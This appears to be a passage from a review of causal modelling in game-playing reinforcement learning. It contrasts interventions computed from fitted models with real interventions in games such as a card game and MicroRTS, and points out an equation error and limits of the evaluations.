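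Running the game could also reveal mistakes in the equations. The model sets the variable LandDrop to 1 if the player has a land card in hand, and then predicts one more mana next turn. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe playing a land as setting LandDrop to 1, but under this equation, playing the only land in hand would change it to 0. A player who has a land but doesn't play it also wouldn't gain the predicted mana.

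They also trained an agent that uses the six factors to assign credit for its actions. It won more often than a standard PPO agent with two of five decks and less often with the other three, but each deck had only two training runs. Training rewarded agreement between the agent's estimates for each factor and the causal model's predictions, so the two could agree after successful training even if the causal model is wrong.

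### Computed interventions and real ones

The approaches differ in how much a person has to supply and in what would expose an error:

| Method | Who chooses the variables | How interventions happen | What would reveal a wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekić and colleagues | a program, given a target | real shifts to actions | wrong predictions for new shifts |
| Madumal and colleagues | people, who also draw the graph | computed | taking the other action from a saved state |
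| Wang and colleagues | people, who also supply the graph | computed | changing the feature in the simulator |
| Zhang and colleagues | experts, with a learned graph | mostly computed | changing a unit count in the game |
| Nashed and colleagues | the planner's designers | computed | running the planner with changed inputs |
| da Costa Cunha and colleagues | the benchmark's designers | computed | editing the cards and playing on |

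Researchers can use a fitted model to compute the effects of thousands of interventions in the time it takes to play one game, even when nobody can edit the environment. But these results follow from the model's equations, so computing more interventions with the same model will not show that an arrow is missing or points the wrong way.

If the game can be edited, the two approaches can be combined. A model fitted to recorded play could produce a short list of candidate variables, and an experimenter or a program like AutoExp could then test each one in the game.

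In MicroRTS, for example, the fitted model predicts that an extra blue ranged unit will reduce the number of red heavy units. An experimenter could test this by adding one to a saved state, running the game with and without it using the same seeds, and repeating from many states. They would have to choose where to put the unit. Ranged units can attack up to three squares away, so one near the enemy might destroy a heavy unit while one in a far corner might do nothing. The fitted model uses only unit counts, so it gives the same prediction for both positions.
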